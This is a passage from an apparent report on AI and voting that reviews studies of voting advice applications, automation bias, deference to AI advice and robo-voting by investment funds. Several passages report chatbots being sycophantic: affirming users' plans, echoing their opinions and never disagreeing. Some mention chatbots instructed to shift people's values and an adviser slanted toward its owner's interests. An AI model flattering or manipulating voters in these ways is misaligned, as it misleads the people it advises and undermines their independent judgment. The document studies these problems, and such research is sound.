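She could also delegate the other 180 votes. *Votiverse* (2026), a design for a voting platform, lets citizens name another person to vote for them when they don't vote themselves. Anyone who votes directly on an issue overrides their delegate for that issue without cancelling the delegation. An AI proxy could follow the same rule.

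Leaving the 180 votes blank may be better than delegating them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites experiments by Mooers and colleagues in which delegation did worse than both majority voting by everyone and abstention. Participants had trouble judging who would make a good delegate. These experiments are only indirect evidence about AI, but a voter who never checks her AI adviser will have the same trouble judging it.

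A government could also leave the less important decisions to parliament. *Cloud Voting* (Gersbach and Kolleck, 2026) models a rule that uses turnout to determine whether a citizen panel or parliament decides an issue. When parliament is only slightly biased, the best version lets citizens decide if enough of them turn out and otherwise leaves the decision to parliament. People could then ignore technical questions without handing their votes to a person or software.

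If she keeps all 200 votes, she still has to find the 20 that deserve her time. If the adviser ranks them for her, it again selects before she has decided anything, and a slanted adviser could leave the votes its owner cares about off her list. She can reduce this risk by naming the subjects herself, say housing and schools, and by checking ten of the other votes at random. If the adviser is wrong on one in ten of those votes, her checks will include at least one bad recommendation about two times in three. The checks help only if she can recognize a bad recommendation after 15 minutes.

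## Do voters follow voting advice applications?

The damage a slanted or careless adviser can do depends on how many voters follow it. The longest record of whether voters follow such advice comes from voting advice applications (VAAs). *Do voting advice applications affect party preferences?* (Germann, Mendez and Gemenis, 2023) traces them to a paper-and-pencil test for Dutch high school students in 1989. VAAs only advise, and millions of people have used one and then voted as they liked.

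The Dutch StemWijzer is a typical voting advice application. *In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) describes a version with 30 statements, such as that people aged 65 and over should travel free by train. Users agree, disagree, pick a neutral answer or skip the statement. The tool then shows their percentage of agreement with each party, with the three best matches at the top. Switzerland's smartvote matches voters with individual candidates, who answer the same questions. Its full questionnaire has about 70 statements and its short one about 35, according to *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (Benesch, Heim and colleagues). It lists candidates by their agreement with the user, regardless of party.

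So many voters use voting advice applications (VAAs) that even a small effect on each could matter. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, collected representative surveys from 13 democracies. More than half of voters used a VAA before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. About a third did in Belgium, Finland and Iceland, and about a fifth in Germany, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand. The German share has probably risen since the collection's latest German survey, in 2013. Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025), in *Quality Not Quantity*, say that more than a quarter of the German electorate regularly uses Wahl-O-Mat, which the government's civic education agency runs. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, note that Dutch voters used StemWijzer 6.8 million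 times before the 2017 election, in an electorate of 12.9 million, though some used it more than once.

### From odds to votes

Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz pooled 55 effects from 22 studies covering 73,673 participants and 25 elections in nine countries. They found an odds ratio of 1.87 for turnout, which was mostly self-reported, and 1.44 for vote choice. Most of the vote choice studies measured whether people switched parties, either since the last election or during the campaign.

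The odds of voting are the number of people who vote divided by the number who don't. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who didn't use a VAA voted, which gives odds of 70/30, or 2.33. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.87 gives 4.36 voters for every non-voter among VAA users, or 81% turnout. Odds that are 87% higher therefore mean turnout only 11 percentage points higher in this example. If 90% of non-users had voted, the same odds ratio would add only 4 points, because few people would be left to mobilize.

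The table applies the same arithmetic to both outcomes. The 70% is an assumption, and the 18% is roughly the share of people who switched parties in an experiment by Frese and colleagues.

| Outcome | Without a VAA | With a VAA, all studies | With a VAA, experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted | 70% | 81% | 74% |
| Switched parties | 18% | 24% | 19% |

The last column uses the odds ratios from experiments alone, 1.24 for turnout and 1.04 for vote choice. Neither is statistically significant. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz call these estimates fairly precise, but the 95% confidence interval for turnout runs from 0.90 to 1.72. If turnout starts at 70%, that range covers everything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10. So the experiments give little reason to believe in a large effect on turnout, but they don't rule out a useful one.

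The evidence on knowledge is even thinner, with only four studies. On average, VAA users knew slightly more than non-users about where parties stood (a partial correlation of 0.09, with a confidence interval that just includes zero), but in the largest study they knew slightly less.

### Why experiments find less

Most of the studies with large effects compared people who had chosen to use a VAA with people who hadn't, and these groups differ in many other ways. In surveys after three Swiss federal elections, Benesch and colleagues found that smartvote users reported turnout 16.9 percentage points higher than non-users. But users were also younger, better educated and more interested in politics. In 2015, 26% of voters with a university degree used smartvote, against 14% of those without one. Some people may also have opened smartvote only after deciding to vote, to find out whom to vote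 for, in which case the tool didn't cause them to vote.

Surveys have other problems. In an early study of smartvote, about 40% of the users who answered said it had positively influenced their decision to vote. Germann and Gemenis (2019), in *Getting out the Vote with Voting Advice Applications*, point out that people are poor judges of what influenced them, and that those who volunteer for such a survey aren't typical users. Even good election surveys overstate turnout. In the Swiss survey of 2007, 69% of respondents said they had voted, but actual turnout was 48%. A check against official records in one canton suggests that this happens mainly because voters are more willing than non-voters to answer surveys, and less because people lie.

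The large estimates are also hard to believe when compared with the effect of canvassing. According to research that Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz cite, a doorstep conversation with a canvasser raises a person's chance of voting by about 0.8 percentage points in Europe and 2.5 in the United States. It would be surprising if a few minutes on a website had several times that effect.

Experiments avoid self-selection by encouraging a randomly chosen group to use a VAA, but some of that group don't use one and some of the control group do. In one German experiment, 65% of the encouraged group used a VAA, as did 29% of the control group. In a Swiss one, the shares were 83% and 69%. If using a VAA raised turnout by 5 points, turnout in the two German groups would differ by only 1.8 points, because the encouragement changed the behavior of only 36 people in every 100. In the Swiss groups it would differ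 by 0.7 points. This dilution is worst in the countries where VAAs are most popular. Researchers can correct for it, but in a small sample the corrected estimate will be very uncertain.

The usual measure of vote choice, the number of people who switch parties, is also poor, because good advice can keep people with a party as well as lead them away from one. Among 100 users, for example, ten might stay with a party they were about to leave because the tool ranks it first, while ten who would have stayed with their party leave because the tool ranks a different one first. The tool would have changed 20 votes, but an experiment that counts only switchers would find no effect because their number would be the same as without the tool.

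### Two answers from Switzerland

Using official election results avoids these problems. Swiss cantons adopted smartvote for their own parliamentary elections at different times, so Benesch and colleagues compared changes in voting between cantons that had just adopted it and cantons that hadn't, using 135 elections in 23 cantons between 1995 and 2018. Introducing smartvote raised turnout by 0.06 percentage points, which is practically nothing.

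Smartvote seemed to change how Swiss voters filled in their ballots. They can take a party's list of candidates, delete some names and write in candidates from other parties. Votes for these write-ins made up 21% of all votes on average, and smartvote raised their share by 2.5 percentage points. The share of ballots that voters altered in any way rose by 2 points. Both results are only borderline significant. No party clearly gained or lost, apparently because the votes that parties lost to each other roughly canceled out.

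Smartvote gave out recommendations equal to about 17% of the number of voters. If only its users changed their ballots, a 2.5-point change across all voters would mean that users' share of cross-party votes rose by roughly 15 points. This estimate is rough and has a wide margin of error, but advice plausibly has more influence on which of several dozen little-known candidates voters pick than on which party they support.

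Germann and Gemenis did find an effect on turnout. Among 3,578 respondents to the survey on the 2007 federal election, they weighted the non-users to match the smartvote users as a group in age, education, past voting, political activity and other traits. After weighting, the odds that a user had voted were still 1.8 times those of a non-user. That corresponds to a 7.7 percentage point higher chance of voting for each user, or about 1.2 points of national turnout. Results for 2011 and 2015 were similar.

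Matching only removes differences that the survey measured. To look for others, the researchers checked whether people who used smartvote in 2007 had also voted more in earlier cantonal elections, for which no smartvote existed. Before matching, these future users had been 8 points more likely to vote in those elections. After matching, the gap disappeared, which suggests that matching had accounted for general enthusiasm for voting. But the confidence interval still allows a remaining gap of up to 6 points, and the test can't detect people who decided to vote in 2007 in particular and then looked for advice.

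The findings of the two Swiss studies conflict less than they seem to. Benesch and colleagues' turnout estimate has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so an overall rise of 1.2 points would just fit within it. The studies also covered different elections, one for cantonal parliaments and the other for the national parliament. Still, the cantonal study's results don't depend on who chose to use the tool or on what people said afterwards, so the best guess is that smartvote brought few additional people to the polls.

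### Experiments that recorded the advice

The newer experiments record which party the tool recommended to each person, so they can test whether people moved toward that party. Germann, Mendez and Gemenis built six experiments into real VAAs in Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Spain and the UK in 2019. The tools gave every user advice, but randomly asked about their support for each party either before or after showing the advice. Seeing that a party was a good match raised people's stated likelihood of voting for it by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Seeing a bad match usually lowered it by about as much.

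This method works with real users, but it measures only their first reaction, because the people who answer before seeing the advice see it a moment later. To find out whether the effect lasts, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues followed 3,350 people through the 2024 UK general election. They sent half of them to a VAA called WhoGetsMyVote, and participants needed a code from its results page to finish the survey and get paid. Nearly all (99.7%) completed it. The other half answered the same 25 policy questions but saw no result, so the researchers knew what the tool would have advised them.

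Right after using the tool, people were 3.7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for their top-ranked party than people who hadn't seen the ranking. Three days later the gap was 3 points. In the election it was 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Turnout didn't change detectably. When the researchers counted only how many people had switched parties, as most earlier experiments had done, they found no effect at any stage, which supports the suspicion that the earlier experiments missed a real effect.

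British voters often have reason to vote for a party other than their favorite, because small parties rarely win constituencies. About 14% of participants said they had voted tactically. When the researchers replaced those votes with each person's preferred party, the effect after the election rose to 3 points. Advice may therefore change more votes under proportional representation, the system in many countries where VAAs are popular.

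Frese and colleagues studied an election of this kind, the European Parliament election of June 2024, with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France. They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use a VAA called EuroMPmatch, which Hix had helped to develop, but only about 40% of them used it. The encouragement had no detectable effect on turnout, party switching or scores on a short political quiz, even after the researchers adjusted for the people who ignored it.

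They then looked at what happened when a party narrowly came first in someone's results. Suppose a user agrees 71% with party B and 70% with party A. The extra point of agreement should hardly affect her vote by itself, but it puts B at the top of the screen. If users in such cases vote for B noticeably more often than for A, the top position is probably the cause. Coming first raised a party's chance of getting the user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on how the researchers set up the comparison. The result held in many versions of the analysis but was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the closest cases, about half the original range. It fits well with the British estimates, though it is weaker evidence of causation than a randomized comparison would be.

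The evidence from Cyprus is more mixed. Ioannidis (2025), in *The power of alignment*, ran an experiment with 17,349 users of a voting advice application before the 2021 parliamentary election. Some had to say how they would vote before seeing their results, and others afterwards. Of those who first saw a ranking of the parties, 74.1% intended to vote, compared with 63.3% of those who hadn't seen any results. They were also more likely to name a second party they would consider (54.7% compared with 42.3%), but no more likely to choose a party that matched their views well.

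The rise in intended turnout is weak evidence that more people voted, because Ioannidis asked about it immediately and didn't check later whether people had voted. The finding that people didn't move toward better-matching parties is harder to dismiss. However, the ranking did move people toward better matches when they named a hypothetical second vote, which the Cypriot system doesn't allow. Seeing the ranking seems to have widened the range of parties people would consider without changing their first choice.

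For *Closing the information gap in competitive authoritarian regimes?*, Andı, Çarkoğlu and Banducci (2023) interviewed a representative sample of adults in Istanbul face to face around the 2019 local elections, and showed half of them their own position on a political map of the candidates. Seeing the map influenced which candidate people chose, but the effect was gone within two months. A voter who uses a VAA in the last week of a campaign may therefore still act on its advice, but one who uses it in spring for an autumn election probably won't.

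### Who moves

Undecided voters seem to respond most. In the British experiment, seeing the ranking made people without a clear voting intention 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote for their top match, but had practically no effect on people who had already decided. Undecided voters also responded more strongly in two of the six experiments by Germann, Mendez and Gemenis, one in Spain and one before the UK general election. People with little interest in politics responded more strongly in two of the six as well, one in Greece and the other before the same UK election.

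In Istanbul, the voters who changed their choice were mainly centrists. They may have been easier to move because they stood between the main camps, though many centrists have firm loyalties. None of the six experiments found that younger voters were easier to influence, although researchers have often expected them to be. In the 2024 British study, people who identified with a party changed their ratings of the parties just as much as people who didn't.

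Frese and colleagues found that coming first in a user's results helped a party more when the top two parties clearly differed in ideology. This is the opposite of what we would expect if voters used advice mainly to break ties between similar parties. Perhaps a voter who sees two similar parties at the top concludes that either will do and sticks with the one she already liked. Mendez and Triga, who analyzed randomized experiments in five countries, likewise found that the effect of advice depends on both its content and who gets it.

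The effect of the advice probably also depends on how carefully people read it. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues also ran an experiment on the public version of WhoGetsMyVote, with about 29,000 ordinary users. Seeing the advice raised these users' stated likelihood of voting for the top party by about half as much as among the paid participants. Differences in age, education and political interest explained little of this gap. The researchers suspect that the paid participants read the results more carefully.

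### From a questionnaire to a conversation

In the experiments, VAAs change a few votes in every hundred. If nearly all users simply voted for their top match, the effects would be far larger. Going by the effect that Frese and colleagues found, a party wrongly ranked first for a million users might gain roughly 20,000 to 60,000 votes. On this evidence, the voter's final say greatly limits what a bad adviser can do.

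But people who don't follow advice haven't necessarily checked it. A man who has voted for the same party for 30 years may ignore the result without thinking about it. Better evidence that users weigh the advice comes from the British study, where people accepted much of what the tool told them but acted on only part of it. Right after using it, they rated their top match 1.2 points closer to them on policy, on a 0-to-10 scale, than people who hadn't seen the ranking did, but their stated likelihood of ever voting for that party rose by only half as much. They presumably also cared about things the questionnaire left out, such as the party's leader, its record in government and its chances of winning.

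A chatbot can take all of these things into account. A voter can tell it that she dislikes the party leader or wants to keep a particular candidate out, then ask for a recommendation. She has less reason to discount its answer than a VAA's, because it already includes the considerations that made her hesitate. The closer fit may make the advice better, but it will also make it harder for her to treat the recommendation as one input among several.

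A VAA's format also limits how far it can persuade. It gives the user a ranking of many parties but no reply if she disagrees. A chatbot can name a single candidate, answer objections and keep talking for as long as the user likes. If the paid participants in Britain moved about twice as far as ordinary users because they read more carefully, a conversation that holds people's attention could also have a larger effect.

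A chatbot could explain the questions better, though. Kamoen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which VAA users had trouble understanding about one statement in five. Some didn't know a term, and others didn't know the current policy. They rarely looked anything up and usually guessed. Confused users treat "neutral" and "no opinion" as interchangeable, but StemWijzer counts a neutral answer when it calculates the match and leaves out a "no opinion", so their guesses can change which party comes first. Researchers have begun to test VAAs with a built-in chatbot that answers users' questions about the statements.

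The biggest gap in the evidence is that most VAA studies look at elections in which voters choose among parties they have known for years. VAAs barely moved voters who had already decided. But almost every voter starts out undecided about a candidate for county judge or a technical ballot measure, and many of the Election Day requests to Claude for help deciding were about choices like these. The British result for undecided voters is therefore a better guide for them than the average effect. The effect in these contests could be well above 6.7 points, because even the undecided British voters knew the parties they were choosing between.

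## Do people check AI advice on questions of value, or defer to it?

Even if undecided voters follow advice readily, bad advice will do limited harm as long as they check it first. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people check machines, mostly in cockpits and hospitals, where a gauge or a later diagnosis can show that the machine was wrong. Voting advice is often harder to check. A voter who doubts a chatbot's description of a candidate's record can look the record up, but she has no similar way to check whether the candidate it recommends suits her.

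### Two ways to miss a machine's mistake

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation, as when a voter backs a candidate because a chatbot misreported his record. They make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it, as when a chatbot's summary of a school bond leaves out the tax increase that pays for it and the voter doesn't look for one.

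Skitka's *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, measured how often people miss events that a computer fails to flag and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer that announced when they needed to act, and they knew that it sometimes erred and that the gauges never did. On six of 100 occasions, the computer failed to give an alert. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the computer gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

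The students with the computer still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84 for those without it. A tool can improve people's average performance while making them worse at catching its failures.

Expertise reduces deference to wrong AI advice but doesn't eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

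Other studies have found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' estimates, experts replaced a correct judgment with a wrong AI suggestion in about 7% of assessments (38 of 560). Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. That could matter for voters who fill in their ballots at the last minute.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that most resembles a chatbot with links to its sources. In it, 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

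In 48 cases, the doctor started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Doctors abandoned their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported the model, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These doctors had looked at the sources, as Rikki Powers did when he opened some of Claude's links before voting, but looking didn't stop them from abandoning right answers. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, since doctors already drawn to the model's answer may have been more willing to see support for it in the sources.

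### Distrust, trust and the weight of advice

Other researchers have worried that people trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015, according to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. In their forecasting experiments, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it and became less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* reports that this happened even in a task where the humans' errors were nearly twice as large as the algorithm's.

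Logg and colleagues later found the opposite, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. Experiments of this kind often measure the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first opinion to advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final opinion − first opinion) ÷ (advice − first opinion)

Suppose a voter rates her support for a ballot measure at 40 out of 100, an aid suggests 80, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her rating and the aid's, so the weight of advice is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely.

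Earlier research cited in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that people usually give other people's advice a weight of about 0.2 to 0.3. Logg and colleagues found that people gave algorithmic advice a weight of 0.35 to 0.45 in perception and forecasting tasks. But *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice a weight of only 0.15 to 0.30, even outside their own field.

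Expertise may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists rated identical advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but doctors from other specialties showed no clear difference. Hardly any voters are experts on the candidates for county judge, so most might behave like the non-experts. People also rely more on algorithms as a task gets harder, according to *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, though they prefer human advice on some questions, such as how funny a joke will be.

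A moderate weight of advice can be enough to decide a vote. If the voter who starts at 40 gives the aid's 80 a weight of 0.3, she ends at 52 and votes yes. A voter who starts at 10 and gives the same advice the same weight ends at 31 and still votes no. The advice changes only the first voter's vote, which fits the finding that VAAs mostly move undecided voters.

The weight of advice also can't show whether anyone checked the advice. A voter who reads the ballot measure and then moves ten points toward the advice gets the same score as one who moves ten points because she thinks the software is probably right.

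### When there is no right answer

People may resist AI advice more on moral questions than on others, because they expect moral advice to come from someone who understands human experience. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites earlier research in which people distrusted algorithms for seeming to lack a mind. But people may also defer more on moral questions, because they have no reliable independent measure that could show the advice is wrong.

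Some people do defer to AI on questions of value. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes users who repeatedly sought approval for their spending, dating or career choices, accepted the AI's verdicts and began to describe their own behavior in its terms. These cases don't show how common the pattern is. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, counterarguments from a language model substantially changed people's judgments about moral dilemmas, but no group heard the same arguments from a person. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) and *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots instructed to shift people's values can do so, but an ordinary voter's chatbot usually has no such instruction.

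*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary advice with real money at stake. Participants in a lottery decided in advance how to split a £97 prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some talked it over with ChatGPT, some talked with another participant, and some decided alone. Of the 572 participants, about 420 made a decision, and the rest served as the human advisers.

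People rated the chatbot's advice as more trustworthy than the human advisers' (5.6 versus 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and more rational (5.8 versus 4.5). But their donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount, averaging £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The margin of error is wide enough that the chatbot could still have reduced donations by as much as £10.

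The chatbot gave people little to reject, so we can't conclude that they checked its advice and rejected it. It was sycophantic, tending to go along with whatever the user already thought. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged a plan outright. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. But in conversation, when it suggested an amount at all, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' average.

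Sycophancy makes an uninstructed chatbot less likely to pull millions of voters toward its own preferences. But it also makes the advice a poor check on a voter's first impression. She may take the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion when the chatbot has mostly repeated her own. Participants who found their adviser more sycophantic also suspected it less of manipulating them.

### Sycophantic advice can still change decisions

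In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether a sycophantic chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean. The study covered 1,510 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investments, charitable choices, forecasts and support for a policy. Each person faced ten of the decisions and first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary consumer products, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

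Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's initial leaning, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, their choices were about one standard deviation apart, and talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. The narrowing was no different for moral or subjective decisions than for others. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's initial leaning, and the gap was about the same as without a chatbot.

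Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and allow for it. A user who knows that a chatbot tends to agree can ignore its praise and still learn from its objections. This would fit the finding that people's choices converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments or facts, and more among people who use AI at least weekly. If the explanation is right, experienced users do check advice in a sense, by allowing for the chatbot's tendency to agree. But these findings are correlations, and the conversations also made people more confident in their choices, including on subjective questions where nobody could say whether the choices had improved.

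The donation experiment is compatible with this result. Suppose half of a group plans to give £10 and the other half £50. If advice moves the two halves to £14 and £46, everyone has changed their donation but the average is still £30. Such shifts can't have been very large in the experiment, because donors' first figures strongly predicted their final ones.

Neither experiment involved a real party or candidate. Conlon and Schwardmann included a voting task, but in it participants decided whether to pay 30 cents to vote for a policy that would earn them two dollars. They warn that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved. They also cite a study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard chatbots didn't change people's views on four highly polarized political issues.

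A smaller and less controlled study took place in the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, gave 331 people in Germany a chatbot that worked partly like a voting advice application. Users could ask it anything, then respond to up to ten policy statements and get a ranking of parties. They typically spent ten minutes with it, and 39% responded to all ten statements. Most felt they understood the political landscape better afterwards.

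The researchers then interviewed ten of the users, who described both reflection (examining an opinion in a way that could change it) and rationalization (finding reasons for an opinion one intends to keep). One user contrasted the chatbot with clicking through a questionnaire and said "you had to think: okay, why am I actually for or against it?" The conversation also gave this user reasons for opinions they already held. Reflection and rationalization are hard to tell apart, even for the person doing them.

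The interviews also suggest that people don't check as much as they think they should. Several users said that voters must verify what a chatbot tells them, but few questioned its claims, and nobody remembered a specific error. One user, who had a negative view of AI and had never used a language model, still took the recommendations at face value until reminded that they might be inaccurate. Only then did this user notice that the chatbot had echoed their opinions and never disagreed. Ten interviews can't show how common any of this is, and the study had no comparison group. The users were also unusual in that 88% had already used the German VAA Wahl-O-Mat, and less practiced voters may question a chatbot even less.

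### When checking improves the vote

More checking doesn't always produce better votes. Suppose 90% of an aid's yes/no recommendations match the view a voter would reach after careful thought. If she follows all of them, 90 of every 100 votes match her views. If she instead overrides ten of those 100 at random, she reverses about nine that matched and one that didn't, so only 82 match.

She does better if she can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Say she overrides half of the ten wrong recommendations and 5% of the 90 right ones. She gains five good votes and loses four and a half, so checking all 100 recommendations leaves her with 90.5 good votes, only half a vote more than if she had followed every one.

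In general, if the aid is right with probability *p*, checking improves the fit only when she is more than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the aid is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely. The table shows the same two ways of overriding with better and worse aids.

| Share of recommendations that fit | Follows all of them | Overrides 10% at random | Overrides half the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones | How many times likelier she must be to override a wrong one |
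|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 77% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 70% | 66% | 81.5% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 90.5% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 89.2% | 94.6% | 99 |

The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment didn't meet this standard. They scored 82.6%, but the study's counts imply that they would have scored 87.5% if they had always copied the model's answer. They corrected about a third of its wrong answers but also rejected about a tenth of its right ones. They were therefore roughly three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one, but with a model this accurate they needed to be seven times as likely to match its score. Voters may do no better. The Californians who misread a 1980 rent control measure and voted against their own views would have overridden good advice if they had still misread the measure.

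The calculation doesn't justify accepting everything, because a voter doesn't know how good the aid is in a particular race. An aid that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time about obscure judges, or about a candidate its owner dislikes. The same checking habits that gain her half a point when the aid is 90% accurate gain her 17 points when it is 60% accurate. Checking therefore hurts her slightly when the aid is very good and helps her a lot when it is bad. The calculation also counts only how well votes fit the voter's views. Some philosophers object to moral deference, which means relying on someone else's judgment of what is right, even when that judgment is good.

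### Making people check

Telling people to check the computer's advice has done little to reduce errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew the simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. Some were told they must verify the computer's messages, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure reduced errors, nor did adding a second crew member. A disclaimer under a chatbot's answer that it can make mistakes will probably not reduce them either.

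Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand helped somewhat. Those who learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those who had ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events that the computer failed to report. A voter who had this training might question recommendations more often and still not notice what a summary left out.

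Showing the reasons for a recommendation can make people more likely to accept it even when it is wrong, according to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026). Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A chatbot that says a measure raises property taxes can link to the exact clause, which takes a minute to read. To check its claim that a judge is fair-minded, a voter would have to read the judge's decisions. Showing reasons also gives voters more to read, and can give them false confidence when the reasons look better than they are.

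Designers can also make people answer before they see the advice. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a feature designed to make users think instead of accepting advice automatically. *AI Watchdog* reports that such features have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment all answered before seeing the advice, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the model contradicted.

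A voter who answers first has to form an opinion about a race before she knows anything about it, and a sycophantic chatbot that sees her guess will find arguments for it. An aid could avoid the sycophancy by recording her answer without passing it to the model, then showing it to her beside the model's, so that she would at least see any disagreement.

Forced pauses and questions such as "why might this be wrong?" demand more patience from users. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which users often found the features that best reduced overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. A one-minute pause before each of the 26 measures on the Oregon ballot would add 26 minutes. Someone who finds this annoying can switch to another chatbot, so a company has little reason to add the pause unless its competitors do too. Friendlier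 prompts don't suit everyone either. In the German study, some users enjoyed the chatbot's offers to discuss a topic further, but one who already followed politics closely found them repetitive.

People may also check more if they feel responsible for the result. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator with automated equipment that sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the equipment and made fewer errors, perhaps because they were already more careful people. Because the ballot is secret, voters can't be held accountable for their choices, so an aid can only appeal to their own sense of responsibility. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing signs that were never there, which is a reason to distrust surveys that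 ask voters whether they checked a chatbot's advice.

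## What shareholders do when their ballots are filled in for them

Investment funds have taken voting advice for decades, so their records show how much they keep checking it over years of real votes. A fund that owns shares in a company can vote on its board members, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. According to Paul Rose, a law professor at Ohio State University, funds and other institutional investors own about 70% of publicly traded shares. They have more votes than anyone could study, and the fund manager Vanguard alone voted on nearly 169,000 items in 2018.

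Many funds therefore hire a voting adviser, usually called a "proxy adviser". (In finance, a proxy is a vote cast on a shareholder's behalf, so the name has nothing to do with AI proxies.) Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the US market. They recommend votes and also run the websites where funds cast them. On Glass Lewis's site, a fund's ballot for each company meeting appears with the recommended votes already marked. The fund can change the marks and submit the ballot itself. If it does nothing and has switched on automatic submission, the site submits the ballot on a date the fund has set, usually four days before the meeting.

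The site's pre-filled ballot is only advice when automatic submission is off. If automatic submission is on, the site submits the ballot unless the shareholder stops it, as some AI proxies would.

### Funds that nearly always agree with their adviser

Robo-voting is when a fund automatically votes its shares as an adviser recommends. In *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), John Matsusaka and Chong Shu describe their study of more than 65 million votes by 14,582 mutual funds from 2008 to 2021. Funds don't usually disclose their adviser, so the researchers inferred it from the formatting of the voting reports that funds file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They counted a fund family, meaning all the funds run by one firm, as robo-voting if about 99% of its votes in a year matched the recommendations of its adviser or of company management.

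About a third of fund families met this test in 2021. Roughly 22% voted with ISS, 4% with Glass Lewis and 6% with management. With a stricter cutoff of 99.9%, the total was 20%. Robo-voting became more common between 2009 and 2013 and has stayed about as common since.

Robo-voting rarely decided elections, because the fund families that did it were mostly small. They cast about 2% of the votes in recent years, and the winning margin was smaller than their share in fewer than 2% of elections. Matsusaka and Shu warn that their study left out pension funds, which they suspect robo-vote a lot, and that the few close elections may be the most important ones. The small effect also depends on votes being weighted by shares. Citizens have one vote each, so if a third of them robo-voted, they would cast a third of the votes.

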